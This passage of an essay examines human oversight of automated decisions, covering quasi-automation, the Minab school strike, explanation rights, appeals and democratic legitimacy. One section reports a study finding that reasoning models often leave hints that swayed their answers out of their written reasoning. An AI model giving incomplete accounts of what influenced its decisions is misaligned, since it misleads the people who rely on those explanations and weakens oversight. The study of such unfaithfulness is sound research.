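One of Wagner's examples is software that scores airline passengers by how likely they are to be criminals, using booking records and social media data. Police officers then decide whom to search. In theory they can ignore the software, but Wagner thinks they very rarely do, partly because police forces use the searches to test and adjust it. He also points to the lack of time, citing an estimate from Frontex, the EU's border agency, that a border guard has on average 12 seconds to judge whether a traveller is legitimate. If a search is a mistake,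 the officer is personally liable, but he found no framework for holding the software's developers liable.

Drivers of partly self-driving cars are in a similar position. Studies that Wagner cites found that a driver needs around 10 seconds to regain basic control of the car and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. A driver who has only two seconds to react can do little to avoid a crash but can still be blamed for it.

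Wagner proposes seven signs of quasi-automation. Four are that the person has little time, lacks the right qualifications, gets little support, or can't see all the relevant information. Another is that she has to adapt to the system when it should be adapted to her. She may also lack the authority to change decisions, or seldom use it. The last sign is that she carries legal liability, and the more she carries, the more likely it is that the organisation has put her there to carry it. Wagner doesn't say how many signs are enough or test them on real systems, so the signs are best used as questions for an auditor.

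Quasi-automation can also deprive people of protection, because some legal safeguards apply only when no human is involved. Wagner wants those safeguards to cover quasi-automated decisions too. He points to EU aviation rules, which call for a "just culture" in which front-line staff aren't punished for mistakes that are reasonable given their training, although gross negligence is still unacceptable. Investigators can then ask why the organisation made the mistake likely. For automated decisions, this would mean holding the deployer responsible for the whole arrangement, including how much time and authority it gave the reviewer.

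### Review as an excuse

The policy scholar Ben Green argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse by giving agencies an excuse to use flawed systems. An agency may be unable to defend letting a faulty algorithm decide alone, but it can say that an official checks every result. If the official can't correct the faults, the rule has helped the agency adopt a system it should have rejected. Green would therefore require agencies to provide evidence that their proposed oversight works before they use the algorithm.

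The EDPS similarly criticises treating review as a safety net, because an organisation that expects its staff to catch errors may test the software less thoroughly. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, sometimes gave unsafe or incorrect advice. Its providers assumed that doctors would notice, but many lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it confidently.

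Green's argument doesn't rule out every imperfect system with an imperfect reviewer. An agency may have good reason to use them if the two together treat people better than the process they replace. But the agency has to compare them with the old process, and the Wisconsin trial shows that such a comparison is possible even in a court.

A reviewer can make the application of a rule more accurate or more humane, but she can't give the deployer a right to impose it. In Robodebt, a reviewer who checked whether the software had averaged someone's income correctly would have found nothing wrong with the arithmetic, but the averaging rule was unlawful. According to the EDPS, many employees passed debt notices without properly reviewing them, under targets that rewarded volume. More careful staff might have stopped some of the debts, but only if they had been allowed to question the rule.

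### Speed and the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Minab School Strike*, Shrivastav's news report on a Bloomberg investigation. American forces were using the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled intelligence and command platform powered by Palantir.

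O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, an average of one every 86 seconds. This average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a given target, since many teams can work at once and planners can prepare targets in advance. But former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up.

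The software's role in the Minab strike is still disputed. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, and also blamed outdated intelligence, a rushed targeting process and deep cuts to the teams responsible for protecting civilians. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that a Pentagon investigation found outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting both contributed, but the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, traces the basic problem to military records that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed.

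David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a person made the final decision. If he is right, human involvement did not save the school. More time might not have helped either, because a reviewer with an outdated record could have discovered the mistake only by checking another source, such as a recent satellite image. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. That is especially difficult when a recommendation follows logically from incorrect information.

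### What effective review needs

People can improve on machines, as they did when identifying birds, but a deployer has to create the conditions for this. The EDPS adopts four conditions from research by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs a practical way to intervene, the information to evaluate the decision, the authority to override it, and "fitting intentions", meaning she is trying to prevent harm. The EDPS adds organisational requirements such as enough time, proper training and regular audits.

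Time is the easiest of these to check. At 12 seconds each, one person could review 10,000 cases in about 33 hours. At ten minutes each, the same cases would take nearly 1,700 hours, or most of a working year. An agency that has set aside only 33 hours of staff time for them can't claim that each case gets a ten-minute review.

A reviewer with independent information can compare it with the machine's answer. She might interview the claimant or see the original documents. The EDPS also suggests that she record her own judgement before seeing the machine's, as some radiologists do, so that the machine is less likely to influence her. Two reviewers can assess a case separately for the same reason. Both methods cost more. Recording a judgement first suits only decisions that aren't urgent, but two people working in parallel can make even fast, safety-critical work such as air traffic control more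 reliable.

A reviewer's authority to override the machine depends on what happens to her when she uses it. If she has to justify every override to her manager but never has to justify agreeing, she will learn to agree. The deployer could ask for reasons in both cases, at least for a sample of decisions. Training should include examples of the system's failures, since experiencing them can reduce automation bias. The professionals in the European experiment put their company's interests first, so a deployer that wants fair decisions has to reward fairness too.

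Human review needs to be measured because good and bad review can look alike. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Wagner would regard such rare disagreement as a warning sign, but it could also mean that the recommendations were usually right. In the invented example, the reviewer does not approve the machine's decisions automatically, yet she agrees with it in 96.6% of cases, and fewer than half of her 344 overrides are correct. The override rate is therefore useful only alongside a check of whether the overrides were right.

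Airport security software inserts images of fictional weapons and other threats into the X-rays that staff are screening, and immediately tells staff whether they spotted them. Other deployers could copy this method. A benefits agency, for example, could give its reviewers test files for which it already knows the right answer, with the machine's decision wrong in some and right in others. It could then count how many wrong decisions the reviewers catch and how many right ones they wrongly overturn, and put both figures into the formula to find out whether the reviewers are helping.

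## What are people owed when a machine decides about them?

A reviewer works for the deployer and usually sees a case before the decision takes effect, so the decision subject also needs ways to protect herself. In the United States, these protections come largely from due process, the principle that a government must follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's liberty or property. The legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that agencies had automated decisions about welfare, child support and air travel without keeping the procedures that made such decisions fair.

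### Notice, reasons, correction and appeal

A deployer can owe people four things, and it can provide one while failing to provide the others.

Notice means telling someone that a decision is coming or has been made, so they can respond in time. Citron describes benefit systems in California and Texas that ended people's payments without warning. Other systems wrongly listed people as owing child support, and courts ruled against some who didn't know there was a case.

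People who are given reasons for a decision can judge whether it is worth challenging and what to argue. The Texas system and a similar one in Colorado kept no audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each step, so their notices explained very little. Citron wants every system to keep an audit trail.

Correction lets a person fix a wrong fact without disputing the rule. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that someone talking to a loan officer can mention an error in her credit file, while an online applicant may have no way to report it.

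An appeal lets a person dispute the decision itself, including the rule behind it, before someone with the power to change it. Citron worries that hearing officers will trust a computer's output too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. American courts disqualify an officer who has a personal or financial stake in a case, but not one who assumes that computers are right. Citron would have agencies train officers about this bias and require them to explain in detail any reliance on a system's output.

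Appeals also cost money, and American courts weigh costs and benefits when deciding how much procedure a person is due. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, they consider what the person stands to lose, how much an extra safeguard would reduce mistakes, and what the safeguard would cost the government. Citron argues that this test works poorly when courts apply it to software one case at a time.

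Suppose an expert would charge $30,000 to find out why a program stopped a woman's $4,000 benefit. The fee is far more than her benefit, but if the same fault would stop the benefits of 500 other people, finding it protects another $2 million, and the corrected program costs almost nothing to run. By contrast, a school that gives a suspended pupil a full hearing would have to pay for another hearing each time it suspended someone. Faults that affect many people do occur in benefits programs. Colorado's system applied unlawful income and asset limits to breast cancer patients, apparently because of a programming error. It also asked food stamp applicants whether they were beggars.

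### Officials are opaque too

Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, thinks the law requires officials to give reasons because their minds are hidden and they are prone to bias and error. A written reason, even if it doesn't accurately report what the official was thinking, lets other people check whether the law allows it, whether the facts support it and whether the office applied it to the next person. Strandburg therefore rejects a common defence of complex models, that nobody can see inside an official's head either. If officials must give reasons because their thinking is hidden, an opaque model can hardly be exempt.

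Reasons are also useful inside an institution. The people who write an ordinary rule can read it and imagine where it might go wrong, which they can't do with a model too complex to follow. Officials also need to understand a rule before they can make sensible exceptions to it. Strandburg observes that a judge can apply a fixed blood-alcohol limit without knowing its basis, but can't sensibly depart from a recommended sentence without knowing what it is based on.

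Strandburg cites Talia Gillis and Josh Simons, who argue that institutions should justify the design of their models to regulators and other public bodies with real power over them, rather than to individuals. A regulator can see patterns that no single applicant can. But a regulator that approves a model won't notice that one woman's file contains somebody else's debt, so people need individual explanations as well.

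### Three kinds of explanation

A lender might score applicants as 2 × income − 3 × debt, with both in thousands of euros, and approve anyone who scores at least 40. A woman with an income of €30,000 and a debt of €8,000 would score 60 − 24 = 36, so the lender would refuse her.

The lender could show her the whole rule because its model is interpretable, meaning that a person can follow how it gets from the facts to the result. She could check the arithmetic and would see that the lender ignores her rent and savings.

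The lender could instead list the factors that counted against her, as American lenders have long done by giving "principal reasons" for a refusal. But the order of the list depends on whom the lender compares her with. Compared with an applicant who has an income of 35 and a debt of 5, she loses 10 points on income and 9 on debt, so income comes first. Compared with one who has an income of 32 and the same debt, she loses only 4 points on income and still 9 on debt, so debt comes first, even though nothing about her or the rule has changed.

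The lender could also give her a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for her to get another result. Several such explanations would be true in her case. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving counterfactual explanations for all automated decisions, including favourable ones.

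| What changes | Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 30 | 8 | 36 |
| She earns more | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| She owes less | 30 | about 6.7 | 40 |
| Some of both | 31 | about 7.3 | 40 |

Wachter and colleagues want an explanation to help someone understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. A counterfactual can partly serve all three purposes without revealing how the model works. The lender only has to vary the inputs and see when the decision changes, so the method also works on a model with millions of internal values. A counterfactual can also expose mistakes. If the woman owes 6 and not 8, she learns that the error matters, because her true score is 42.

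Ideally, a counterfactual describes the smallest change that would have been enough to change the decision, but which change is smallest depends on how it is measured. Paying off about €1,333 of debt is a smaller change in euros than earning €2,000 more, but a larger one as a percentage, at about 17% of the debt against 7% of income. Wachter and colleagues prefer to offer several counterfactuals, chosen partly by what the person can change.

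Each row of the table gives a sufficient change, but not a necessary one. She could get the loan without earning more, for example, by reducing her debt. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), which sets out a formal theory of such explanations, finds that nearly all existing methods produce one type of sufficient reason. She therefore can't use those methods to find out which changes she must make whatever else she does.

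### What a counterfactual leaves out

None of these counterfactuals explains why debt should count one and a half times as much as income, or why the threshold is 40. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual describes what the decision-maker believes, whether or not the belief is sensible. Their example is someone who trusts people more if they are Capricorns. A lender that used star signs could truthfully tell an applicant that she would have got the loan if she had been born in early January.

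Sometimes a counterfactual does reveal a bad rule. The three researchers tried their method on a model that predicted law students' grades from earlier grades, an admission test and race. According to the counterfactuals, two of the five people in their example would have received an average prediction if their test scores had been higher and they had been white. They couldn't act on this because they couldn't change their race, but it would be strong evidence for a complaint.

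Advice about income and debt may be hard to follow as well. A counterfactual changes one fact and assumes the others stay constant, but in life they move together. If the woman takes a job that pays €3,000 more but borrows €2,000 for a car to get there, her score is 66 − 30 = 36, the same as before. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) lists this assumption among several that people overlook. Another is that the model stays the same. If the lender raises its threshold to 44 while she is earning the extra €2,000, it will refuse her again.

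The lender also chooses which of the true counterfactuals to give her. It doesn't know whether she would find it easier to earn more or to pay off debt, and she may not know either until she tries. By picking one, it steers her towards a change that may be much harder than the alternative.

### Should important decisions use only simple models?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that using interpretable models from the start would avoid many of these problems. She calls a model a black box if it is secret or too complicated to understand. Developers often explain a black box by building a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin objects that the imitation can't be fully faithful, because if it were, nobody would need the original. If the two models agree 90% of the time, the explanation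 is wrong for one person in ten, and those people can't tell that it is wrong.

An explanation can match a model's predictions but give the wrong reasons for them. Suppose a model uses only age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race. A second model built to imitate it could reproduce its predictions by using race. Anyone who relied on the imitation to explain the decision would then wrongly tell a defendant that the original model had flagged him for being black.

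Complicated models also make clerical errors more likely. COMPAS, the reoffending tool, needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3% if each form had only three entries. COMPAS also does not take into account how serious the current crime is. Rudin suspects many judges don't realise this, though they would see it at once in a model they could read.

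Her alternative for the same task is a one-sentence rule found by an algorithm. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from one Florida county, the rule was about as accurate as COMPAS. It is also easy to see and object that the rule flags every man aged 18 to 20, even one with no record, whereas the same flaw might go unnoticed for years in a black box.

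Strandburg explains that developers choose complex models because these can always fit the training data more closely, but a closer fit to old cases doesn't guarantee better predictions about new ones. Rudin responds to the common objection that simple models are less accurate. She maintains that the difference is usually small where the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age or income. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to understand the results and correct the data improved accuracy far more. She also suspects that when many different models do about equally well on the same data, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

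This argument is weaker for images, where Rudin accepts that complex models have a large advantage, though she thinks some can be made partly interpretable without losing accuracy. In 2018 she had not yet found an important decision that needed a complete black box. Medical diagnosis may now be such a decision, because a short list of rules seems unlikely to match the language models that diagnosed difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

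Others reply that interpretable models take more expert time to build and that a company can't charge much for a very simple rule. Some lenders also fear that applicants would game a published rule. Rudin answers that a good credit score should improve only when someone becomes more creditworthy, so gaming is a sign of bad design. That is a high standard, given that borrowers already open unneeded credit cards to raise their scores.

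Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain important decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder rule would require anyone introducing a black box to report how well interpretable models perform. This seems hard to oppose, because without that comparison nobody knows whether the black box is more accurate. But a simple model can still be unjust, as Robodebt's averaging rule was.

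### Do language models give their real reasons?

A language model can explain a decision fluently and still leave out something that influenced the decision, so a refusal letter that copies the explanation may be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning it wrote before answering mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%.

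Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. They were also tested on exam questions, not benefit claims. But the same problem could arise in a benefits office. A caseworker's hostile note in a file might tip the model towards refusal, while the letter to the claimant mentions only her income.

Strandburg's argument suggests that such a letter still has some value, since the claimant can check whether her income justifies a refusal. But she can't tell from the letter what influence the note had. The agency can find out by removing the note and running the case again, several times if the model's answers vary. This counterfactual test is better evidence than the model's own account because it depends on what the model does.

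### The right to an explanation in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check. The company that ran the check, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, told her little except that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent even suggested that her credit was very good. It would not tell her more because, it said, its method was a trade secret.

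The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Scholars had long disagreed about what that meant, and Wachter and colleagues had argued that it created no binding right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question by recognising "a genuine right to an explanation".

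The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the customer to understand which of her data it used and how. The Court requires this because people can't effectively contest a decision they don't understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't follow them. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. The Court added that a national court could accept a counterfactual explanation that shows how much different data would have changed the result.

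By this standard, the imaginary lender would probably satisfy the Court by stating its rule in plain words, because the rule is simple. A lender that used a large neural network would have to find another way to describe what it did.

The Court held that a company can't refuse to explain a decision just by claiming trade secrecy, and that Austria can't keep a law that generally lets companies do so. But the customer has no automatic right to see everything. The company must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much she may see. The same applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data. For example, an expert in the Austrian proceedings had proposed giving her a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check whether the company was telling the truth.

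The compromise protects her only if the authority has the skill and time to examine the material. Counterfactuals do not remove the conflict either, because useful ones reveal how the model decides. If the refused applicant learns that either an income of 32 or a debt of 6.7 would have been enough, and guesses that the rule is a straight line, she can work out the whole rule.

### How much is a right of appeal worth?

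Some of the best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the American health plans that private insurers run for mostly older people. These plans often require approval before they will pay for a treatment. Insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests in 2023, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025), by the health research organisation KFF. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

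Appeals therefore changed fewer than one refusal in ten (0.117 × 0.817 ≈ 9.6%). The refusals that nobody appealed weren't necessarily right. If appeals against them had succeeded half as often, about 1.15 million more would have changed. The true number could be much lower, since people tend to appeal when they have a strong case, and some win by sending in a missing document. The figures cover decisions by both staff and software, so they don't show whether automation makes appeals more or less successful. But they do show that a deployer can't assume that people who don't appeal agree with the decision.

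People may have sensible reasons not to appeal. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses a woman €300, and an appeal would cost her €100 in time and travel. If she has an 80% chance of winning, she should expect to gain €140, but if she thinks her chance is only 20%, she will expect to lose €40 and won't appeal. Telling her how often similar appeals succeed could change her mind without any change to the procedure. Citron warns that inadequate notice, by contrast, discourages people from asking for a hearing.

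A right that few people use can still make a deployer more careful, because any case might end up in court. That incentive is weak if each successful appeal costs the deployer only one payment. Robodebt, for example, continued despite many defeats in individual tribunal cases. The incentive would be stronger if losing an appeal obliged the deployer to look for everyone else affected by the same fault, which software makes fairly easy. A deployer could also check a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed, to estimate how many mistakes appeals miss.

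## Who is entitled to decide by machine, and is public acceptance enough?

Explanations and appeals limit how a deployer uses its power over people, but they don't justify its having that power. A bank could score applicants accurately, explain every refusal and correct its mistakes, and an applicant it refused could still ask what gives it the right to decide about her. The bank can answer fairly easily, because it lends its own money and the law lets it choose its borrowers, but the question is harder for a company that sells courts a formula for predicting who will reoffend.

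In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that researchers often treat evidence that a system is accurate, fair or efficient as if it also showed that the deployer is entitled to use it.

### Deciding well does not create a right to decide

Stone and Mittelstadt separate competence from entitlement with the example of an excellent investor whose friend spends impulsively and likes risky shares. The investor cares about the friend and would manage her money better than she does, but has no right to take it over. The developer of a model that predicts better than judges do is in the same position. The developer has shown skill, but needs some further reason to have power over defendants.

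The comparison is imperfect because your friend can manage her own money, while a defendant can't decide her own bail. Someone else must have that power, and it makes sense to consider skill when choosing who, but even a skilled candidate has to be appointed by others.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, asks three questions about any power: what it is for, how its holder uses it, and who holds it. In a bail case, the "what" question is whether the court is pursuing a proper goal, such as getting defendants to turn up for trial. The "how" question is whether it follows rules that people can know in advance, treats similar cases alike and hears the defendant's side. The "who" question is why a magistrate decides and not her neighbour. (Lazar uses "legitimacy" for the "how" question and "authority" for the "who" question. Stone and Mittelstadt use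 "legitimacy" for the "who" question, which is closer to its meaning here.)

Lazar thinks that power over other people always needs justifying because it threatens their liberty, equality and collective self-government. People lose some liberty if someone else can wrongly interfere in their lives, they are no longer equals if one of them can control the others, and their community does not govern itself if a few members control the rest. A good enough purpose can outweigh these objections, but they are still a reason to find a better arrangement.

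Power can therefore be illegitimate even when it would be wrong to stop using it. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of the law against murder in apartheid South Africa. The regime had no right to rule, but it was better for it to enforce this law than for nobody to do so. Similarly, a hospital might reasonably keep using an unauthorised system that saves lives while it seeks authorisation.

### When does automation need a new justification?

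Stone and Mittelstadt don't think every automated system needs new permission. An employer already entitled to choose its staff can usually do so with software. Who is entitled to decide has to be reconsidered when automation brings in a new decision-maker or changes what an existing one can do.

Northpointe, which developed the reoffending tool COMPAS, gained influence over pre-trial detention that had previously belonged to the state, and judges began to rely on scores that were hard to examine. Lazar points out that the company's chief executive could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling its engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness, which only legislatures and courts could do before such software existed.

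A language model can bring in its supplier's values less visibly. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes an experiment in which he and two colleagues gave four models three versions of a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five. In two versions, Claude was very reluctant to sacrifice the one, while the other three models were quite willing. When the researchers told the models which moral theory to follow, Gemini's answers changed considerably and Llama's hardly at all. Newer models may respond differently, but an agency that uses a language model to help write or apply rules could be adopting a moral position that none of its officials chose. It would have to run similar tests to find out.

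Furendal (2025) warns in *Automated Decision-Making in the Public Sector* that a handful of multinational companies, selling to a world market, will probably develop most of the systems governments use, while each government applies them under its own laws and in its own circumstances. Voters can remove the minister who bought a system, but they have no such power over a foreign supplier.

Philosophers have proposed several grounds on which one person may rightfully hold power over another. Stone and Mittelstadt examine three: consent, public reason and democratic authorisation. A court's risk tool and a lender's credit model show how each ground works in a public and a private system.

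### Consent

If you agree to let someone decide for you, their power over you no longer conflicts with your freedom, because you chose it. But consent counts only if you know what you are agreeing to and have a reasonable alternative.

Someone facing a risk assessment in court may not know how the tool works, and she can't take her case to a court that doesn't use it. Her signature on a consent form would not inform her or give her an alternative.

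The loan applicant seems freer, since nobody forces her to apply. But she may not realise that software will decide, and Stone and Mittelstadt think she arguably also needs to know about the data behind the model and how the lender uses its output. That may be asking too much, since patients validly consent to operations without understanding much about surgery, as long as they know the main risks and alternatives.

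The lack of alternatives is more serious. If every lender uses a scoring model, an applicant can avoid being scored only by not borrowing. Someone with savings might manage this, but someone who needs the money to fix the car she drives to work can't. Poor and marginalised people tend to have the fewest alternatives, so they are the most likely to face systems they never freely accepted.

Consent works better when little is at stake. A person who dislikes how a service recommends films can easily cancel it. A lender could make consent more meaningful by offering a human assessment at the same price and without a long delay, although applicants would still need to know enough to choose between the two.

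### Public reason

The philosopher John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essential parts no reasonable person would reject. People defending that constitution must rely on public reasons, meaning widely shared beliefs, ordinary reasoning and uncontroversial science. They could appeal to freedom of speech or equal political rights, for example, but not to the teachings of one religion. In 2018 the researcher Reuben Binns suggested that public reason could also settle disagreements between people who use algorithms to make decisions and people subject to those decisions.

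Stone and Mittelstadt object that shared reasons do not settle the details of a design. Suppose a court can choose between two thresholds for its risk tool. Of 1,000 defendants, 200 would reoffend if released.

| Threshold | Detained, would have reoffended | Detained, would not have reoffended | Released and reoffend |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lenient | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Strict | 150 | 150 | 50 |

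The strict threshold prevents 50 more people from reoffending but detains another 100 who would not have reoffended. People can accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether this is worth it. They may weigh a burglary differently against a lost job, or disagree about how much detention harms mental health and family life. They can all be reasonable, so public reason doesn't determine which threshold the court should choose.

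A lender faces the same difficulty. Everyone can see that it shouldn't refuse people because of their star sign, but reasonable people disagree about whether it may consider an applicant's postcode, or how many extra defaults it should risk to lend more in a poor district.

Stone and Mittelstadt allow two exceptions. Some systems may be so important to major institutions that they form part of the basic structure of society, and Rawls designed public reason for that structure. People with similar values, such as members of one profession, may also share enough beliefs to settle the details among themselves.

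Public reason can also rule out a bad option without identifying the best one. It wouldn't help the court choose between the two thresholds, but it would exclude a tool that gave some citizens fewer basic rights than others. This matters wherever a majority might favour such a tool.

### Democratic authorisation

Power also makes people unequal, because some decide for others. A democracy can reduce this inequality by giving citizens equal influence over who holds power and within what limits. Those who lose a vote must live with a decision they dislike, but they had as much say in it as anyone else. Stone and Mittelstadt consider this the most promising ground for legitimacy. In the abstract of the final version of their paper, *Legitimate power, illegitimate automation* (2025), they add that consent and public reason can make some systems legitimate, but that democratic authorisation applies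 more broadly.

The public can authorize automated decisions through its legislature, without voting on software. Laws and regulations give insurers the right to sell insurance, set how much capital they must hold, and forbid discrimination, but parliament doesn't set anyone's premium. In the same way, a legislature could decide whether courts may use risk tools, how to balance needless detention against further crime, and what a developer must disclose. Statisticians would then build a tool to meet those requirements. The choice between the two thresholds would still be controversial, but people accountable to voters would have made it.

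Lenders already have democratic permission of this kind, because banking and anti-discrimination laws let them choose borrowers within limits. It is less clear which new methods that permission covers. If a bank programs its existing points table into a computer, the parties and their powers stay much the same. But if it buys a model that scores people by how they use their phones, the bank can learn things about them that lawmakers may never have considered. Stone and Mittelstadt say that a power needs new justification when it changes, but they don't say how large the change must be.

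Winning an election also doesn't entitle a government to decide by machine. Ministers in an elected government approved Robodebt, but they had no legal authority to raise debts from averaged income. Stone and Mittelstadt hold that representatives are answerable only if elections are free, voters have clear policies to judge and people can contest decisions afterwards. A government that bought a system quietly and announced it after the election would not meet these conditions.

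Real democracies also fall short of equal influence, because rich people and companies have more. Stone and Mittelstadt answer that legitimacy comes in degrees, so an imperfect democratic process can provide some. The problem is harder for visa applicants, who are subject to a government's decisions but can't vote in that country, so a vote by its citizens doesn't make the two sides equal.

Democratic approval also doesn't guarantee a good decision. A majority could authorise a harsh or useless system, and Stone and Mittelstadt accept that equal influence doesn't ensure good outcomes. A properly authorised system may still fail Lazar's "what" and "how" questions.

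### Why authority has to be visible

Lazar adds that people must be able to tell whether those who govern them have the right to do so. He imagines a town that decides to appoint 100 residents as litter constables. A computer picks them in secret and keeps no record. The next day, someone who says she is a constable orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. You cannot tell whether she is a constable or an impostor. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its constables authority.

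If he is right, a government can't authorise a decision system properly and then keep its workings secret. It must be able to explain the system to any reasonably competent citizen, well enough for her to judge whether officials are using it within their powers. She doesn't need to follow every calculation, and an explanation of the system as a whole is often enough.

This gives explanations a second purpose. A claimant needs one to understand and challenge the decision in her own case, but Lazar thinks governments owe explanations mainly to the political community. If a secret system gives the claimant exactly the benefit she deserves, she may have no complaint, but other citizens still do because they can't check how power is being exercised in their name.

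### Reasons and expertise

*When is automated decision making legitimate?* takes a different approach from Stone and Mittelstadt. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan think legitimacy depends partly on whether a deployer has good reasons for its rule, applies it consistently and lets people challenge the result. They think even private companies owe people this when the stakes are high, because deciding someone's future on a whim is disrespectful.

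Stone and Mittelstadt reply that these are "how" and "what" requirements. An organisation may not be entitled to apply even a sensible rule. They worry that focusing on the quality of decisions helps illegitimate deployers, who can improve their software and then claim that their power is legitimate.

The two positions are closer than they seem, because Stone and Mittelstadt accept that whoever grants a power can attach conditions to it, and that a deployer who breaks those conditions acts without authority. For example, if a law lets an agency refuse benefits only for stated reasons, the agency's right to refuse depends partly on the quality of its reasons.

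The same point supports the legal scholars Calo and Citron, who argue in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021) that government agencies owe their power to their expertise and ability to adapt, and give up both when they automate. Stone and Mittelstadt answer that expertise affects how well someone uses power but doesn't entitle her to it. Calo and Citron can accept this. If a legislature gave an agency a task because of its staff's expertise, and the staff pass the task to software they don't understand, the agency is no longer doing what the legislature authorised.

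Calo and Citron accept that agencies may use modern technology, but only when it strengthens the case for giving those agencies power. The legal scholar Coglianese is more hopeful that it will. He suggests that algorithms might serve democratic institutions more faithfully than officials do, though perhaps with less empathy. Whether they are more faithful depends on how well designers can turn the legislature's goal into a target variable.

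### Does AI need democratic approval of its own?

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes calls for many more people to take part directly in decisions about AI. He argues that participation uses resources in ways that lead to injustice, duplicates existing government bodies and creates its own moral blind spots. He also denies that AI creates a new demand for legitimation.

*Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) sets out this last argument. Democratic participation takes time and money and may lead to worse decisions, so it needs a justification. One justification would be that an institution coerces people, affects their whole lives or involves them in a shared system of cooperation. Himmelreich thinks AI does none of these things by itself. A court, for example, can lock people up with or without software, so any coercion comes from the court.

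Stone and Mittelstadt reply that the issue is who holds power, not coercion. Even if courts detain no more people than before, a company now has a role in detention that it didn't have, and someone must explain why. This is convincing where automation does change who holds power, as with COMPAS, but it has little force against a court that puts its own published rules into its own software.

Maas and Moreno Inglés answer that AI does coerce people, because hospitals, banks and courts all use it, and nobody in a modern society can opt out and still live a normal life. This stretches the meaning of coercion a long way. Nobody can easily avoid electricity either, and few would say that each use of it needs its own democratic mandate. Their argument is a better case for regulating AI in general than for consulting the public about each system.

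In practice the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Himmelreich wants to make the existing administration more democratic, and Stone and Mittelstadt also want to rely on existing legislatures and regulators. Maas and Moreno Inglés go further and favour giving representatives of affected groups real power, including the power to reject a system before anyone builds it. Organisers often invite people to comment on a design after the decision to build it has been made, which can make a project look approved when nobody had a chance to refuse it.

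### The threat of algocracy

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher Danaher worries that people will accept rule by algorithm because it works. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do, even if some officials remain involved, rather than one in which machines seize power.

He adapts an argument by David Estlund about rule by experts. If good results make a government legitimate, and some people are better at getting results, it seems to follow that they should rule. Estlund rejects this because rulers must justify their power in terms that the people they govern can understand and accept. Danaher makes a similar argument about algorithms:

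1. A legitimate public decision procedure must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.
3. Growing reliance on algorithms therefore threatens legitimacy.

The public may be unable to follow how an agency decides even if the agency has everyone's permission to use their data and publishes its entire model. This concern is therefore different from the more familiar one about privacy.

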